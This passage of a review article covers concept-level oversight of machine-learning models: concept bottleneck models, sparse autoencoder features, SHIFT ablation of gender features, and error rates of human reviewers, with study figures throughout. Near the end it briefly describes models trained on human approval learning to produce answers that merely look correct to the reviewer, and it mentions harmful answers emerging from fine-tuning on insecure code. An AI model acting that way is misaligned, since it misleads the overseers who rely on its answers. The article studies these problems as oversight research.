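The discovered patterns also helped correct a model that detects toxic comments. For each pattern, the researchers balanced the toxic and harmless comments with and without it, then retrained the last layer of BERT. Accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study using the same retraining method with groups labelled by people had reached 70.1% for the lowest-scoring group. The software found patterns matching six of the eight labelled identity groups, but missed "male" and "female".

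Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages to RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In one part of the collection, length and formatting marked many of the rejected answers. In the part about factual accuracy, headings helped distinguish preferred from rejected answers. In the part about safety, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal. A person still has to decide whether that pattern is a shortcut, and it may not be, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. The researchers did not test whether any reward model relied on these patterns.

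The edits are imperfect too. The researchers checked 100 of them and found that 94 had kept the correct label. An edit that removes one pattern can also change other things. The software can't find a shortcut that nobody can express as a true-or-false test on the text, such as a bias towards a topic or writing style.

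## Overseeing AI systems through human-readable concepts

In concept-level oversight, a supervisor inspects the concepts that a model relies on, such as "striped breast" or "female", as well as its answers, and approves, corrects or removes those concepts. Labelling words or editing film reviews also changes what a model learns, but the person doing it still has to judge the finished model by its answers. Engineers can build a model that has to predict through a list of named concepts, which somebody must choose in advance as relevant. Alternatively, they can search an existing model for concepts it has formed by itself and delete the ones that somebody judges irrelevant.

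### Predicting through a list of concepts

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. To build one that identifies birds, researchers choose concepts such as "striped chest", label the training photographs that show each one, and train a detector to estimate the probability c that each concept is present. A simple formula then predicts the species from those probabilities alone:

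log odds of the species = b + Σ (wₖ × cₖ)

Suppose b is −1 and a striped chest has a weight of 3. If the detector gives the stripes a probability of only 0.1, the log odds are −0.7, which means a 33% chance of that species. A person who can see the stripes changes 0.1 to 1, and the chance rises to 88%. Making this correction only takes a look at the bird, so it is easier than the earlier judgment that stripes belonged on the list.

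Information can also leak past the named concepts. Suppose the detector usually gives striped chests a probability of 0.95 in one species and 0.7 in another, because it also responds to background colour. Both scores count as "striped", but the formula can use the difference between them to tell the species apart. A supervisor who reads only the concept's name won't know that the model is using the background.

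In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models help people make decisions. They ran two experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the model's six concepts included time pressure and a request to reply. In the other, people classified sparrows as one of two species using six visible concepts. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of help. The table shows the share of items participants classified correctly.

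| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which participants could change | 83% | 83% |

Participants did better when they saw the model's concepts than when they had no help, but they did not do significantly better than with its answer alone in either experiment. The benefit was clearest when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, participants who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The sparrow experiment showed no significant benefit of this kind.

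Participants noticed some of the detector's mistakes. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts it had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With emails, where concepts such as time pressure are harder to judge, the figures were 22% and 9%. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for the answer alone, but people who make corrections may be more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding people who made no changes made no difference with emails.

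The researchers had already chosen six concepts that predicted the answer, so participants judged whether each concept was present, not whether it mattered.

### Robots with a known rule

When a concept bottleneck fails on real data, researchers often can't tell why, because nobody knows the complete list of relevant concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), models sort pictures of invented robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The researchers wrote the rule that connects body parts to types, so they know which parts matter and by how much.

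An ordinary network without concepts classified 88% of the robots correctly. A bottleneck model with the right seven concepts reached 84.5% by itself and 92.0% after a perfect corrector fixed its concepts. The researchers then simulated annotators who had seen only some of the robots. The training pictures showed six of the ten kinds of foot, so the annotators' list had a concept for each of those six but none for whether feet were pointed in general. With this list, the model reached only 85.7% even after perfect corrections. It correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet, which the corrector had no concept to describe.

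When a corrector makes mistakes, correcting more concepts can help less. A simulated expert who judged each concept correctly 80% of the time raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% when correcting at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% when correcting all the uncertain ones. A language model judged the concepts about as accurately on average, but it achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with the expert's 42%. This was because it did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

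Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a plausible mistake about relevance. Both types of robot can have knees, and the detector could barely detect them, so a supervisor might reasonably forbid the model to count knees as evidence against one type. But under the true rule, knees were evidence against that type. The ban lowered training accuracy only from 93.0% to 91.5% and improved accuracy on new robots before any corrections, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the mistake. Correcting the concepts then added only 1 or 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without the ban, and the restricted model ended up less accurate than the unrestricted one.

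Because labelling concepts by hand is expensive, developers often use software to do it. When software labelled the robots' concepts, perfect corrections lowered the basic model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, the researchers replaced each of the detector's probabilities with the detector's yes-or-no answer. This didn't change which concepts the detector judged to be present, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The formula had been relying on leaked information, like the difference between 0.95 and 0.7 in the bird example, and any correction erased it.

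Small errors add up when an answer depends on many concepts. In a second task, models checked Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If a detector makes independent errors on 1% of concepts, it will get at least one concept wrong on 24% of boards. With errors on 3% of concepts, that rises to 56% of boards. Lowering the image resolution made each detector only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

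The bottleneck models still did much better on this task than an ordinary network. On clear images, each could classify at least half of the boards without help at a target accuracy of 99%, while the ordinary network could classify only 3%. But the rule for a valid Sudoku is fully known, and few real tasks have such a complete list of concepts.

### Letting data choose the concepts

Researchers have tried to avoid missing concepts by taking them from the network instead of a person's list. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a program that breaks down a network's internal activity into simpler parts. A network represents each word or patch of an image as a list of numbers, x. The SAE learns to rebuild that list as a weighted sum:

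x ≈ b + Σ (fᵢ × vᵢ)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is in this case. Training penalises both errors in rebuilding x and total activity, so only a few of the thousands of features are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. The SAE doesn't produce names, so a person or a language model looks at the cases that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what it represents.

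Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, use software to pick concepts from an SAE. They start with an accurate model, the teacher, whose reasoning nobody can read, and build a bottleneck model, the student, to match its answers. In each round, the software finds the cases where the two differ most and the parts of those cases that the teacher uses but the student ignores. It then scores the concepts that are active there:

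score of concept j = |cⱼ · R| / |cⱼ|

Here cⱼ lists how active the concept is in every case, and R lists the differences between the teacher's answers and the best fit from the concepts chosen so far. The student gains the concept with the highest score, and the process repeats. On six image datasets, the students used an average of 145 concepts and were 0.4 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. When concepts were picked at random, the students needed 231 and were 2.1 points less accurate than their teachers.

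This means nobody has to think of the concepts, but the software can't pick one that the SAE lacks. It also chooses concepts that help the student match the teacher, whether or not they are correct, so a student will copy a teacher's shortcuts. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the selected concepts, and hope that a short list will make shortcuts easier to spot. For three of the datasets, the student needed 27 concepts or fewer to reach 90% of its full accuracy. For photographs of skin lesions, where missing a shortcut could do more harm, it needed 135.

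### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A supervisor can also edit an existing model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called SHIFT on a classifier that predicted from short biographies whether each person was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore succeed by using gender alone, and testing it on held-out data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

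The classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model from 2023. The method has four steps:

1. Software uses SAEs to find the features that most affect the classifier's answers. It estimates how much the classifier's score m would change if a feature's activity were zero: m(x | do(f = 0)) − m(x). This step found 67 features.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature most and the words that it makes more or less likely. The researchers judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women.
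3. Software sets the activity of those features to zero, which is a form of ablation.
4. Optionally, the researchers train the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows how often its answers matched each person's profession and how often they matched the answer gender alone would suggest. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the second column.

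| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features the researchers rejected | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

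For half of the people in the test, such as male nurses, profession and gender point to different answers. We can infer from the figures that the original classifier gave the answer matching profession in only about a quarter of these cases, and the edited one in about 85%. The removal also lowered accuracy when profession and gender pointed to the same answer, from about 99% to 92.5%, though further training recovered some of that loss.

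Removing features gives causal evidence about the classifier, and the test on balanced biographies measures how well the classifier predicts after a distribution shift. Neither is about what leads someone to become a nurse.

### What the reviewer added

The fourth row of the table is a demanding comparison because software chose its 55 features by how much they helped to predict gender in the balanced data, which the researchers did not use when judging features. The researchers' judgments led to the same overall accuracy and to higher accuracy for the worst group, so human judgment replaced a labelled dataset in this test. But the test covered only one classifier and one pair of professions, and the researchers who judged the features had also designed it around gender.

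*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human reviewer with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged whether features concerned gender or profession. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted their instructions to the model where it disagreed with them. After that, agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, so the model was only a moderately good substitute.

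They then scored many SAEs by how well removing their features corrected a biased classifier, with and without the language model's verdicts. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.81, so the verdicts made little difference to which SAEs looked best. Even the version without the verdicts relied on human judgment, because it picked the features that best predicted gender, and somebody had already decided that gender was the problem.

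Karvonen and colleagues found that a classifier built on the language model Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, even when its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. On balanced data, its answers matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64%. A supervisor who knew only how biased the training data were would have expected it to rely mostly on gender.

A reviewer also can't reject a feature that the SAE never found. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cut an SAE to an eighth of its size and had software remove the features that best predicted gender. Accuracy at predicting profession was then 80.5% overall and 48.6% for the worst group. After they trained the reduced SAE further on texts similar to the biographies and repeated the removal, accuracy rose to 89.6% overall and 78.8% for the worst group. Software chose the features both times,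 so the improvement came from better features in the retrained SAE.

### Blocking concepts during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned a shortcut. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which instead blocks unwanted concepts while a language model is learning. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, can have side effects. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

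The researchers first look for directions in the model's internal activity that might represent unwanted concepts, using an SAE or a simpler statistical method. A person examines the texts associated with each direction and decides which to block. During fine-tuning, software removes the blocked direction v, which has length 1, from the model's activity h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model can still learn the task from the rest of its activity, but it can't improve by using the blocked direction. Casademunt and colleagues reported that this reduced unwanted behaviour without extra training examples of the behaviour they wanted.

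The reviewer's job is much the same as in SHIFT. If the reviewer misses a direction, the model can still learn to use it, and if the reviewer blocks a useful one, the model has to learn the task without it. To measure what the reviewer contributes, researchers would need to compare the reviewer's choices with directions that software picked without using their meanings.

### Features with misleading names

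A reviewer can be right that a feature is relevant, yet a classifier that relies on it may still fail in new conditions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE features from Gemma-2-9B and tested some of them on altered text. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single feature, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English text on the pairwise measure used for the ankle doctors, but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French.

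Across eight tasks with altered text, classifiers built on SAE features often did worse than ordinary ones built directly on the network's activity. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to improve the SAE classifiers on three tasks by having OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top feature raised the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. Their account of the third task is contradictory. Because the gains were small compared with the losses caused by altering the text, the researchers concluded that spurious features were not the main problem.

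Descriptions can also be wrong. One feature recognised places in Italy almost perfectly, with a score of 0.989, but a language model had described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who relied on that description would have rejected the best feature for the task.

SAE features exposed a real shortcut in the task of telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. One useful feature responded mainly to punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's in a space. But they found they could have reached the same conclusion by examining an ordinary classifier.

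The list of features also depends on chance. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs five times with the same design and compared each feature with its closest match in the other runs. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (pointing in the same direction), the average similarity for large SAEs on three language models was between 0.20 and 0.37. Combining several smaller SAEs raised it to between 0.58 and 0.75. Two reviewers using large SAEs from different runs could therefore be judging very different lists.

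Removing a few features may also do little, because many features can carry the same concept. When Gadgil and colleagues removed the 20 features most closely tied to gender from a classifier of professors and nurses, they closed only 2% to 7% of the gap to a classifier trained on balanced data, depending on the kind of SAE. They suspect the SAE with the worst result had more than 20 similar gender features, so some remained after the removal. Marks and colleagues had removed 55 features from many parts of their network.

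### When most of the features are good

A fairly accurate reviewer can still remove more valid features than spurious ones. Suppose a model uses 100 features, 10 of which are spurious, and the reviewer catches 80% of the spurious features but wrongly rejects 10% of the others. The reviewer then removes 8 spurious features and 9 valid ones, and 2 spurious features remain.

The share of mistakes depends heavily on how common spurious features are:

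| Spurious features out of 100 | Correct removals | Mistaken removals | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 93% |

The SHIFT experiment probably resembled the first row, since its designers had made gender predict profession perfectly and the reviewers rejected 55 of 67 features. A model that somebody has already cleaned up is closer to the last row. Mistaken removals may do little harm if the features were weak or duplicated others, but a reviewer can't tell from a feature's name whether that is the case.

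A second reviewer could help. If the reviewers remove a feature only when both reject it, and their errors are independent, they will on average remove 6.4 features correctly and 0.9 by mistake, leaving 3.6 spurious features in place. But reviewers may share the same errors, as the clinicians in the Chapmans' survey did.

### Where known errors would enter

The errors that researchers have found in other fields would affect different steps of concept-level oversight.

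| Human error | In a concept bottleneck | When removing features |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a strong candidate | The list lacks a concept, and no correction can supply it | The reviewer never sees the shortcut |
| Believing a plausible but false link | The list includes a useless concept or gives a real one the wrong direction | The reviewer misnames a feature or judges it by its name |
| Confusing causes with correlates | The formula uses a concept that fails when conditions change | The reviewer keeps a correlate or removes a cause |
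| Judging inconsistently | Similar cases get different corrections | Similar features get different verdicts |

People seem especially prone to seeing false links when they name features. A reviewer who reads a few texts and finds a label that fits them is in a similar position to the students who looked at the Chapmans' drawings. Expectations could make this worse, as they did for the physicians who misread neutral symptoms once they had a leading diagnosis. For example, someone searching for gender may see it in a feature that responds to first names in general.

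A reviewer can approve a concept that the model uses incorrectly. A reviewer who saw only the name "asthma" in the pneumonia model would keep it, because asthma is clearly relevant. To catch the error, the reviewer would also need to see whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk, and to know how the hospital treated its patients.

### Rejecting is easier than listing

The best defence of concept-level oversight is that much of this evidence comes from harder tasks than reviewing features. The social scientists who chose variables for the Fragile Families models had to think of every useful one, and the models couldn't use any they forgot. A reviewer only has to recognise an irrelevant concept when shown it. If the reviewer rejects only the obvious cases, the model keeps everything else, including useful features that nobody could have named.

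People can also reject some features without knowing anything about causes. Anyone who knows what "professor" means knows that being a man is not part of it, and crowd workers could tell a duck from its background because they knew what "duck" means. The SHIFT result fits this argument well.

The argument is weaker when relevance is disputed or the obvious answer is wrong. Kidney specialists disagreed about whether race was relevant, and a supervisor who banned knees from the robot model would have had good reasons but still been wrong. People who deleted words from a film-review model did not improve it, even with the candidate words on the screen. A causally irrelevant concept can also be a useful proxy for something nobody recorded.

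Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT with a much harder problem in mind than spotting gender in a biography. When developers train a language model on human approval, good answers and answers that merely look good to the reviewer may earn the same reward. The reviewer would then have to separate features for "this is correct" from features for "the reviewer will think this is correct", and the two kinds might have similar names.

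### Checks that don't rest on the reviewer's opinion

Ablation can show whether a model uses a feature, whatever the feature is called, but not whether the model should use it. In the biased biographies, removing either a gender feature or a profession feature would tend to lower accuracy. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases that don't follow the usual link between gender and profession, such as male nurses. This test doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the features, but someone has to suspect that the model relies on gender before collecting the cases.

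A comparison with random removal would show how much the reviewer's choices contributed. In the SHIFT experiment, researchers could repeatedly remove 55 of the 67 features at random and see how often the classifier did as well as it did after the human review. They could also repeat the review with an SAE from another training run and check whether the corrected classifier classifies new cases the same way.

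Researchers can test a feature's name by using it to predict which new texts, including translations and rare wordings, will activate the feature. For a concept bottleneck, they can replace the detector's probabilities with its yes-or-no answers, as Skirzyński and colleagues did. If accuracy drops, the model was using information that the concept names don't describe.

Researchers can measure the reviewer's accuracy directly by planting shortcuts in a model's training data without telling the reviewer what they are. Ablation can confirm which shortcuts the model has learned. The researchers can then calculate what share of those the reviewer catches, and what share of the features they know to be useful the reviewer wrongly rejects. These measured rates would replace the 80% and 10% in the illustration. Planted shortcuts are probably easier to find than natural ones, though, because they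 are limited to what the researchers thought of.
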